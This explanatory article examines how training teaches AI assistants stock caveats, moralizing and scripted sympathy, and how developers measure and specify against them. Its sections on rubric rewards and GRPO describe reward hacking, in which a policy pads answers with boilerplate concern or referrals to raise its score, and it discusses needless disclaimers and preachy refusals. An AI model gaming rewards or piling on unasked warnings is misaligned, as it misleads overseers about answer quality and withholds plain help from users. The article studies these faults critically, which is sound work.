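# Training AI assistants out of stock caveats, moralizing and scripted sympathy

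## What formulaic value-signaling is and how training produces it

Formulaic value-signaling is the habit, common in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, of showing care, ethics or caution through stock wording that does not depend on the user's case. These assistants are large language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how text continues and that developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers consider the habit a fault. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, lists needless disclaimers, unrequested lectures and sanctimonious wording among the things that make an assistant more annoying and less useful. The habit persists partly because the training that makes a model careful and kind can also teach it to repeat any wording that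 a grader accepts as care.

### The three forms

A *stock caveat* is a disclaimer, hedge or referral that a model adds by habit, whether or not the reader needs it. If someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, the stock answer gives a number of days, then adds that the assistant is not a food safety expert and that the reader should consult a professional with any concerns. A more attentive answer gives the same number of days and a caveat specific to rice: any left on the counter overnight should be thrown away, because reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave in it.

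*Preachiness* is moral instruction or judgment that the user did not ask for. For example, a traveler asks for the cheapest flight from Paris to Lyon, and the assistant lists fares, then adds that flying harms the climate and that everyone shares a responsibility to travel thoughtfully. The assistant would do more for the climate by mentioning that the train takes about two hours from center to center and may well cost less than the flight plus the ride to the airport.

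OpenAI publishes examples of this fault in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one, reprinted in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the answer marked as a violation opens with ethical questions to settle before any planning. In another, from the October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks whether to adopt a dog or go to a breeder. The rejected answer leads with the ethics and presents adoption as the better choice. The approved answer still mentions that adopting from a shelter can save a life, but as one of several facts that a person choosing a dog would want.

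*Scripted sympathy* is emotional support that follows the same sequence whatever the user has said. Suppose a father writes that the family dog died this morning and asks how to tell his six-year-old daughter. An assistant following the script would say that it is sorry for his loss, that his feelings are valid and that grief takes time, and then suggest a counselor. An answer to his question would suggest telling her before she notices the dog is gone, and saying "died" rather than "went to sleep", since a six-year-old may take "went to sleep" literally and become afraid of bedtime.

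### When a harmless sentence becomes a fault

Most of these stock sentences are unobjectionable on their own. In OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the approved reply to a user who feels a little lonely is to say sorry, offer to listen or to chat about something else, and ask what would help. That is a decent reply once, but if every sad message drew the same one, users would eventually find out that it had nothing to do with them. Someone who grades answers one at a time can't see this repetition. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that raters scored AI replies as more empathic than human-written ones, although most of the AI replies followed a single template.

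Repetition also makes warnings less useful. When a caution appears under every medical answer, readers can't use it to tell which answers are dangerous, and they presumably learn to skip it.

Some caveats are necessary. Askell and colleagues want Claude to point users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a human life is at risk, even if the business deploying the model has told it to stick to other subjects. They also allow for advice to take care around medication thresholds. A developer who trained a model to stop warning people would remove the needless food safety disclaimer, and quite possibly the overnight rice warning too. The rice warning would then be a *lost warning*, a caveat the user needed that disappears along with the needless ones.

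### From a written value to a reward

A developer usually begins with a *specification*, a written statement of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. OpenAI describes its specification as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and concedes that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which rests on five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

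That is close to the opposite of a formula. But a published sentence changes a model only after somebody converts it into examples or scores for particular answers, and the attention to circumstances can be lost in the conversion.

Preference training is one way a model can learn formulaic value-signaling. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a *preference reward model* on many such choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including sample responses in line with its values and rankings of possible responses. If those picking the answers have even a slight preference for sympathetic openings, a reward model can learn that preference and apply it to every question.

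The other route uses a *rubric*, a weighted list of yes-or-no items for scoring an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies this method to questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items, labeling each as essential, important, optional or pitfall. A second language model, the *judge*, then scores an answer against the items. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this scoring as turning a fuzzy preference target into a single number, and observes that researchers have mostly worked on improving the rubrics while treating the judge as a fixed detail.

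Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the arithmetic. Let $w_k$ be the weight of item $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the item holds for the answer and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points for each positively weighted item it satisfies and each negatively weighted item it avoids, and the total is always between 0 and 1. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the points earned divided by the points available.

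The obvious grading item for care is "the answer shows concern for the user". This is a *presence item*, which gives credit when the answer contains something. A judge can check it in a moment, and the surest way to pass is to include a sentence that declares concern. An item such as "suggests telling the child before she finds the empty basket" would be much better, but someone has to think of a new one for each question.

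The last step turns scores into changes in the *policy*, meaning the model being trained, seen as a source of answers that training makes more or less likely. Both of these rubric studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, the judge scores each one, and every answer receives an *advantage*:

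$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage measures only how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. Training therefore makes even an excellent answer less likely if the others in its group score slightly higher.

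*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that when the reward arrives at the end of an answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer gets the same advantage. The method can't credit a useful paragraph without crediting the boilerplate above it, so training can also reinforce a stock opening because it appears in answers that scored well for other reasons.

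### A worked example

A rubric for a question about a wrist that aches after a day of gardening might give 5 points for a correct answer, 3 for showing concern and 2 for mentioning professional help. A plain correct answer earns 5 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.5. The same answer with two stock sentences added, one of sympathy and one recommending a doctor, earns all 10 points and a reward of 1.0.

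Suppose the policy writes four answers, three plain and one stock. The mean reward is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.625, so each plain answer is 0.125 below the mean and the stock answer is 0.375 above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.217, gives advantages of roughly −0.58 and +1.73. The two sentences then become a little more likely in answers to similar questions, so later groups may contain two stock answers, then three.

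| Stock answers among the four | Group mean | Plain answer minus mean | Stock answer minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | none in group |
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 1.0 | none in group | 0 |

In the top row nothing happens, because all the answers tie. The formula has to appear by chance at least once before the reward can reinforce it, which is likely for a model trained on many customer service emails. In the bottom row all the answers tie again because they all contain the stock sentences, and this reward gives the policy no reason to drop them.

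Giving the stock items smaller weights helps only while the answers in a group also differ in something weightier, such as correctness. If the two stock items are cut to a tenth, 0.3 and 0.2 points, a plain answer scores 5/5.5, or about 0.91, against 1.0 for the stock one. But the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the gap, so the advantages are still −0.58 and +1.73. Once the policy reliably gets the question right, the stock sentences may be the only difference left for training to act on. GRPO normally includes another term that keeps the policy near a reference copy of the model. This slows the drift, but not by much if the reference copy already writes the sentences often.

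Worse, a wrong answer with both stock sentences earns 3 + 2 = 5 points under the rubric, the same as a correct answer without them. An answer that shows concern through well-chosen advice and does not suggest a doctor, since a mildly sore wrist does not need one, can score at most 0.8.

Real rubrics are longer and real answers differ in many ways at once, so the effect on any one question will be noisier than this. But the facts that earn points change from question to question, while a general item about showing concern or suggesting a referral can recur in thousands of them. A policy can easily learn two sentences that satisfy that item every time.

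Such items also appear in real training schemes. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an OpenAI paper, required an "empathetic apology", one that acknowledges the user's emotional state, in its gentler kind of refusal. Its list also had an item for judgmental language, so the same scheme checked for preachiness and required scripted sympathy. Askell and colleagues suspect that the other stock item in the example, always recommending professional help on emotional topics even when this does not serve the person, could teach a model more generally to be the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

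### Reward hacking

The policy's behavior in this example is a small case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without improving the answers, or while making them worse. The term does not imply that the model intends anything. Reward hacking can happen in two ways, which Mahmoud and colleagues separate by experiment.

In the first, the judge makes mistakes and the model learns to give the responses it wrongly rewards. Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check the rubric items for which the trained model had newly begun to earn credit. Measured by rubric weight, all three rejected 39% of that new credit early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

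In the second case, the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric itself is flawed, as in the wrist example. Even after training with the stronger judge, the three checking models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness and lost almost three for conciseness, with smaller losses in relevance and factual correctness.

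This is good evidence that a rubric can pull a model away from quality, but weaker evidence about stock phrases, which the study did not count. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that appending boilerplate disclaimers is enough to satisfy safety items, and presence items of all kinds carried about nine-tenths of the weight in their rubrics. However, they present this as a plausible explanation and call their analysis correlational.

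The best example of a developer tracing a verbal habit to a single reward has nothing to do with ethics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts how the company trained an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. TechEDT's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company's audit, which compared outputs for the same problem and found that in 76.2% of the datasets the Nerdy reward tended to score those with either word higher. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where no one had rewarded it. OpenAI remarked that a single little goblin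 "could be harmless, even charming", which is also true of most stock sympathy. But stock sympathy is harder to notice than a goblin, because a sentence telling users that their feelings are valid looks like good behavior, so it could spread much further before anyone thought to search for it.

### Where a remedy can act

A developer can intervene at several points along this path. The earliest is the specification, which can identify the formula as a fault and show a better answer. Next is the rubric, where *negative items* can take reward away from an answer that lectures or pads. The developer can also instruct the judge to give no credit for stock wording, even where a rubric item seems to invite it. Another option is to replace the rubric with *holistic comparison*, a choice between two whole answers, so that a padded answer has to beat a plain one on overall quality. Finally, a *diversity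 reward* scores an answer higher when it differs from the model's other answers, so a phrase adds less to the score as it becomes more common.

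## Measuring the formula before changing anything

Every remedy changes the model, so a developer who wants to check whether one worked has to save answers from the old model first. The model's name does not reliably show which version wrote them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review covering eight developers, describes how Xiaomi replaced one of its models in September 2026 with a less repetitive version under the same name. Tests run under that name before and after the change therefore measured two different models.

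Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly tied to what the conversation needs at that point. A program can count how often a pattern recurs, but judging whether it fits what the conversation needs is harder, because somebody has to read the question along with the answer.

### Listed phrases

The easiest way to measure the formula is to list suspect phrases and count how often each appears. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each, and collected 19,928 texts. It measured how often each of 17 fixed constructions appeared per 1,000 words and compared the rates with those in human writing from before ChatGPT, such as Enron employees' emails. A construction scores 0 if a model uses it no more often than people did, and 100 at three times the human rate.

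Most of the well-known phrases on the list no longer distinguished model writing from human writing. In all four kinds of writing, the typical model used "delve", "tapestry", "as an AI" and "do not hesitate" no more often than the human writers did. Only the em dash was far above the human rate in all four. A developer who ran such a list on a current model could easily conclude that the model had no stock phrases left, when it might have acquired new ones.

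OpenAI had "goblin" on its list in November 2025 only because a safety researcher had noticed the word a few times and asked for a check. *Antislop* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which compares a model's output with human text and lists the words and three-word phrases the model overuses.

The goblin investigation also shows why it helps to break a count down by setting. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. An average over all users would have hidden most of that difference. A match is also not always a fault. When OpenAI looked into other creatures, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

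It is usually better to measure caveats by the share of answers that contain one than by their number per 1,000 words. If a developer halves the length of every answer but leaves one disclaimer at the end, the number of disclaimers per 1,000 words doubles, although users see as many as before.

Ready-made scores are of limited use here. According to *Output-Space Search* (2026), EQ-Bench's Slop Score gives 60% of its weight to listed words, 25% to contrasts of the form "not X, but Y" and 15% to three-word phrases. A model could halve that score without telling users to see a therapist any less often. Roongta and colleagues also built a combined score, then tried 500 random sets of weights for its parts. No set preserved the full ranking of the 18 models, so the researchers report the parts separately.

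### Labels for caveats and moralizing

No list of phrases can cover every way of telling someone to see a doctor, so the alternative is to have a judge read each answer and label what it contains. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) did this in *Curbside Chatbots* for 41 models, many of them released in 2026. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, most of them about a mental health condition, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each version came with five different questions, and every model answered each question three times, for a total of 35,055 answers.

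The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, found a recommendation to consult a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and in 66% of answers to clinicians, though some of the latter presumably suggested a specialist. Only 11% of all answers included a disclaimer that the assistant is not a doctor or not qualified to advise. Twenty-one models used this disclaimer less than 2% of the time, while Qwen 3.5 Plus used it 91% of the time. Averaging disclaimers and recommendations into a single "caveat rate" would obscure the fact that many assistants have nearly dropped the disclaimer but almost all still recommend a professional.

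The study can't be used to count how many of those referrals are stock caveats, because it deliberately has no answer key and most of its cases describe people for whom treatment is a reasonable idea. But one of its findings suggests that a referral sometimes replaces information, which a developer who counted only caveats would miss. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients.

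Some caveats are nearly universal for good reason, and training should not make them less common. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine (a sedative that can cause dependence) for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, gave a time limit or said the drug is not a first choice.

The labels are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Two human coders agreed on whether there was a referral in 77% of answers, but most answers contain one, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.39. This may be because a sentence like "a therapist could teach you this technique" is both a treatment recommendation and a referral. For the not-a-doctor statement, which is easier to define, α was 0.79. The judge also found referrals more often than the human coders did, in 85% of the checked answers compared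 with their 74%. A developer comparing two models should at least use the same judge and the same definition for both.

Preachiness is even harder to label. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moralizing in human texts such as newspaper letters and parliamentary debates, uses a dictionary of morality-indicating words to find candidate passages, which annotators then interpret in context. With an assistant, the context includes what the user asked for. A search for words like "should" would flag "You should rest the dough for an hour," which isn't moralizing. It would miss "Have you thought about how your mother will feel?", which is a small lecture if the user only wanted help wording a text to cancel lunch.

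Evidence on how often current assistants moralize is mostly anecdotal. Wu and colleagues, who searched through October 1, 2026, cite an X user who finds Gemini 3.8 Flash's advice moralizing, but the post doesn't include the full prompts or outputs. A developer will have to measure its own baseline for preachiness.

### The order of moves

A phrase list misses scripted sympathy whenever the model rewords it, and labeling sentences one at a time doesn't show the order they follow. Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore recorded what each part of a reply does for the reader and in what order. They distinguish ten of these functions, which they call *tactics*.

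| Tactic | Letter in the template | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Gives their own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry" |
| Validation | V | Reassures the person that the feeling is normal |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates what the person has said |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the person's character or ability to cope |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way of seeing the situation |
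| Advice | A | Suggests something to do |
| Information | I | Supplies facts or resources |
| Self-disclosure | none | Tells of a similar experience of their own |
| Assistance | none | Offers to do something personally |
| Questioning | none | Asks about the person's feelings or situation |

Each reply becomes a string of letters, with repeats in a row collapsed into one. The template is a *regular expression*, a notation programmers use to describe a family of strings:

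`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The caret `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean "any one of these letters", a question mark means that the item before it appears at most once, and a plus sign means that it appears at least once. The template allows an opening expression of emotion, then requires some mixture of paraphrasing and validation. An emotional or encouraging remark may follow. The rest of the reply starts with a stretch of advice, information and paraphrasing, which then alternates with stretches of comfort. A shorter reply also counts if it stops at the end of one of these stretches.

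The stock reply to the father whose dog died offers condolences (X), calls his feelings valid (V) and suggests a counselor (A). This sequence, XVA, matches the formula from beginning to end. A reply that goes straight to how he should tell his daughter, and explains why, doesn't match because its first letter is A.

The first study used 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three models answered each post, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. Human raters coded the tactics in the replies. Because Gueorguieva and colleagues found the template by searching these replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts. This time, three later models wrote replies, a language model did the coding, and the human replies were top-voted Reddit comments.

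| Writer | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| People with psychology training | 40% | 82% |
| *Held-out sample* | | |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |

The range of 60–83% in the held-out sample is the safer estimate for the models. The 6% for Reddit commenters probably makes people look more varied than they are. In 68% of those comments the writer described their own experience, and the template has no letter for that, so a comment that opens with one can't fit. The trained writers are a fairer comparison, and they followed the template less than half as often as the models did. But that compares one model's habits with the combined variety of 27 people, some of whom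 may be quite predictable individually.

Thoughtful and lazy replies can also both fit the template. If the good advice to the father opened with a sentence acknowledging that he has to break the news on the day he lost the dog himself, the letters would become PAI, a perfect fit. Gueorguieva and colleagues similarly note that the models' replies do refer to what the person wrote. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely at what fills the slots.

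These models are old. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and no one seems to have published the same test on a model released in 2026. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an analysis of 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 Luna to Reddit posts. Three soothing moves, including validation and affirming the person's worth, each appeared in 80–93% of replies. However, the model was told to act as a friend or a therapist for two-thirds of the replies, which increased the soothing, and the study did not record the order of moves.

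*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) does look at order. It tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, in conversations with simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. All four proposed solutions before exploring the situation. That fits the earlier finding, since the template gets to advice without asking a question, and in the first study no model asked one in more than 11% of its replies. However, language models played the help-seekers and rated the conversations, so this is weaker evidence about real users. The habit has probably survived in some form, but its current rate is unknown, and a developer can rerun the test on its own model fairly cheaply.

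### What ratings of single answers leave out

Gueorguieva and colleagues also had 500 people rate the replies from the first study for empathy on a five-point scale. The human replies averaged 3.71, while the three models' templated replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

The raters made no mistake. Each read four to eight replies, one at a time, under the posts they answered, without knowing who had written them. Nobody read thirty replies in a row by the same model, which is roughly what a regular user does. Ratings of single replies can't distinguish a model with a hundred ways of comforting people from a model with one, because both could average 4.2.

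Even differences visible within a single answer can fail to show up in ratings. In the study by Chi and colleagues, replies written as a friend agreed more with the user's version of events, while replies written as a therapist more often offered another interpretation. Ordinary readers rated the two about equally helpful, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Repetition across prompts and turns

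To find repetition, a developer has to compare answers with one another. Roongta and colleagues did it with the first five words. If a model answers the same task $N$ times and its most common opening accounts for a share $p$ of the answers, the repetition score is

$$T = \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

This score is 0 when every opening is different and 1 when all are the same. The benchmark multiplies it by 100 and averages over tasks. With four identical openings out of ten, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.33 before scaling. The matching is literal, so "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings.

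Asking one question ten times is also a slightly odd test, since there is nothing wrong with giving the same question the same answer. A formula is a problem when it recurs across different questions. A developer could apply the same score to replies to 500 unrelated messages from unhappy users. Comparing the first few tactics in each reply, instead of the first five words, would also catch paraphrases.

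General measures of variety are no substitute for measuring the formula itself. Roongta and colleagues tried lexical diversity, which measures how varied a text's vocabulary is, but dropped it after all 18 models scored higher than the human writers in every kind of writing.

An assistant can repeat the same tactic turn after turn within a conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, call this *stickiness*, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next. It was 0.50–0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all older models, and 0.27 for people. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same score for the models (0.86) as for people (0.87), so a developer relying on it would have missed the difference in repetition.

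Some of that gap is probably due to length. A model that gives advice in 80% of its turns will follow advice with advice 80% of the time even if the turns are independent, and advice appeared in 64–89% of the models' turns. The human supporters wrote about 21 words a turn, enough for about two tactics. Zhan and colleagues partly address this by checking how often a tactic appears when the previous turn did not contain it. The previous turn made a large difference for the models but little for people. They also found that users were somewhat less willing to come back after stickier conversations (a correlation of −0.29), an effect that rating a single reply would miss.

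### Needed and needless caveats

Readers can tire of warnings that appear regardless of risk, as *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out, so a developer may want to lower its model's caveat rate. But the rate falls whether the model drops needless warnings or useful ones.

Take 1,000 test prompts, of which 200 need a warning. The developer runs them through the model before and after a change in training.

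| Prompts | Caveats before | Caveats after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 that need a warning | 190 (95%) | 120 (60%) |
| 800 that do not | 480 (60%) | 40 (5%) |
| All 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 160 (16%) |

The overall rate falls from 67% to 16%, which is a large improvement for the 800 prompts that don't need a warning. But the number of people who should have had a warning and got none rises from 10 to 80. The bottom row doesn't show how many needed warnings were lost. A developer who has counted the prompts that need a warning can tell from it only that some went without one, because there are 200 such prompts and any overall rate below 20% is too low to cover them all.

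The change seems even better if we look only at the caveats that remain. Before the change, 28% of caveats were on prompts that needed one, and afterwards 75% were. Wu and colleagues propose a more careful measure, the share of all answers that contain an unwarranted instance of a pattern. That share falls from 48% to 4%, which is a real improvement. But it would be just as low if the model had dropped all 200 needed warnings, because it counts only caveats that are present. The developer also needs to count the answers that lack a needed warning.

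Real overall rates have fallen just as steeply. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of answers to medical questions containing a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The two averages alone aren't enough to tell which patients went without a warning they needed.

To split the count, someone who knows the subject should write down which prompts need a warning, and what warning each needs, before seeing any answers. A fluent answer can make its own caveat seem necessary, or make a missing one seem fine. The specific warning matters because a generic caveat can appear on a prompt that needs one and still be inadequate. If the prompt is about rice left out overnight, "consult a professional with any concerns" doesn't warn the reader against eating the rice.

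The developer also has to deliberately collect enough prompts that need a warning. If only 10 in 1,000 ordinary questions needed one, a fall from 95% to 60% in the share that got it would change only three or four answers, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

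## Forbidding the formula in the specification

Once a developer has a baseline, the easiest thing to change is the text that describes how the model should behave. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2022, after a model they were training on written principles began comforting people who had not asked for it.

### A repair from 2022

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model instead of human raters to judge which of two answers was less harmful. For each comparison, the judge read both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The researchers trained a reward model on the judge's choices, then trained the policy to score well on that model.

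Models trained for too long gave worse answers. Some answers were harsh toward the person asking. Most answers to red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful answers, included boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". That sentence doesn't help someone who asks how to pick a neighbor's lock, but it doesn't make the answer more harmful either, and a judge looking for the more harmless of two answers may well favor the one that includes it.

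Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles in response. Under one of the final versions, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer but "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive".

They also softened the targets for the reward model. A preference reward model gives each answer a score $s$ and predicts that the judge will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

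$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Training pulls this prediction toward a target probability $p$, and the two agree when

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 1. A target of 0.99 trains the reward model to score the two answers about 4.6 apart. Bai and colleagues limited the targets to between 0.4 and 0.6, and a target of 0.6 gives a gap of only 0.41. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

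The limit probably helps because an answer the judge overwhelmingly prefers gets the same target as one it prefers slightly, so adding more concern increases the reward very little. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so shrinking every gap by the same factor would not help, as the wrist example showed.

The paper describes the improvement qualitatively, without counting boilerplate before and after. Bai and colleagues changed both the wording and the targets, so their results can't show how much the new wording contributed.

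### Wording and authority

Developers now have written rules against stock caveats, moralizing and scripted sympathy. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", as well as disclaimers, reminders that they are an AI, and more than one apology per context. Refusals should "never be preachy", and warmth should not become saccharine or turn into "therapy speak". Claude's constitution, dated January 2026, has similar language on caveats and lectures.

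OpenAI also gave each section of the Spec a level of authority, which decides what the model should do when two instructions conflict. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users can override a user-level default only by saying so, but they can override a guideline implicitly, because the model may infer from their tone or history that it doesn't apply.

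| Subject | Instruction in the October 2025 Spec | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, disclaimers, repeated apologies | Avoid them when excessive | Guideline |
| Refusals | Never be preachy | Guideline |
| Warmth | Be friendly without therapy speak | Guideline |
| Conversations about mental health | Begin by acknowledging the user's feelings (with sample phrases) | User |
| Legal, medical and financial matters | Add a concise disclaimer, a referral or both | Developer |

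The instructions that can lead to stock wording outrank the ones against it, so on a medical question the developer-level call for a disclaimer takes precedence over the guideline against disclaimers. A sensible reader can reconcile the two, since the guideline covers only excessive disclaimers and OpenAI wants referrals only "when appropriate". But a judge that checked an answer against the developer-level section alone could easily reward a disclaimer on every health question, including the one about how long rice keeps.

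The levels also determine which caveats a user can turn off. If someone talking to ChatGPT about a breakup asks it to stop suggesting a therapist, the request overrides a user-level default, and the model should comply unless there are signs of a danger that a higher-level rule covers. Only the business that builds on the model can turn off disclaimers on medical questions, because they fall under a developer-level section, which outranks a user's message. Askell and colleagues let Claude's users turn off suggestions of professional help in conversations about personal struggles, if there is no sign of risk.

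OpenAI prohibits moralizing somewhat more strongly than caveats. The dog-breeder example, in which OpenAI objects to an "overly moralistic tone", comes from a user-level section on objectivity. In the same section, OpenAI rules out "excessive qualifications" when a question has no real moral ambiguity. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes without calling the question complex.

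### The October 2026 revision

A year later, OpenAI withdrew much of this text. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), citing the Spec's changelog, reports that the revision of October 29, 2026 removed most of the detailed style rules and that style should now depend more on users' preferences. OpenAI says it made the broader change because more capable models have to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

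Newsroom America reports that objectivity is one of the defaults that survived. A user can ask for a one-sided view, but the model should not guess that they want one. This keeps, at least in substance, the section in which OpenAI had objected to moralizing about dog breeders. The guidelines on hedging, disclaimers and therapy speak were the kind of detailed style guidance that OpenAI was retiring, and neither Newsroom America nor KIberblick lists them among what remains. Developers can still copy their wording from the 2025 edition, which OpenAI placed in the public domain.

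The revised Model Spec is less of a move from rules to values than its five headings suggest. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. In this reading, OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character, and the difference between them has, if anything, grown.

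Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI treated the passages it cut on kindness, loving humanity and being curious as stylistic preferences. The objection is reasonable, but a model can also end up performing a trait that is written down for it. OpenAI knew this in 2025, when it rejected two answers to a user's question about how encryption works. It called one dry and the other "performative", because the second gushed about the mysterious beauty of prime numbers.

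The new text could also bring back moralizing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email, and lets the model raise such considerations when appropriate. Some users will welcome this, but a tenant who wants a sharp email to a landlord who has kept the deposit will probably hear it as a lecture. OpenAI adds that the model should not treat its prediction of what users will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This leaves the choice to send the email with the tenant, but the model can still bring up regret.

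The new section on memory contains a more useful idea for caveats. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's instruction that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and explains that the model should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information. The same test would suit warnings, because nearly every subject involves some danger, and that alone is not a reason to mention it to a particular user.

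### How the text reaches the model

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 and 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Developers can train a model on such a text in several ways, which they can combine.

The most direct way to use the specification is to train the model on it, or on other documents that discuss it, as on any other text. The model then learns facts about how it is supposed to behave. This may influence its behavior, but a model can also describe a rule accurately and still break it.

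A developer can instead generate examples by having a model write answers with the relevant part of the specification in its prompt, then keeping the answers that comply. The developer then trains the policy on those answers with the specification removed from the prompt, so that it learns to behave this way without seeing the specification. But the examples can easily carry over the habits of the model that wrote them. If a model has one way of comforting people and is told to avoid therapy speak, it will probably comfort them in the same way with a few phrases removed.

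A judge can also use the specification to grade how well an answer complies with a rule. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) used both generated examples and grading to teach OpenAI's safety policies. A model first produced answers by reasoning about the policy text in its prompt, and a judge that could also see the policies filtered the results for training. Later, during reinforcement learning, a judge with the same access scored new answers.

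A judge is likely to be most consistent on the rules that are easiest to check, such as OpenAI's limit on apologies, "just once per context". But a model can open every conversation with an apology and still comply, because the limit doesn't cover repetition across conversations. Scoring such a rule in a rubric does not remove this problem.

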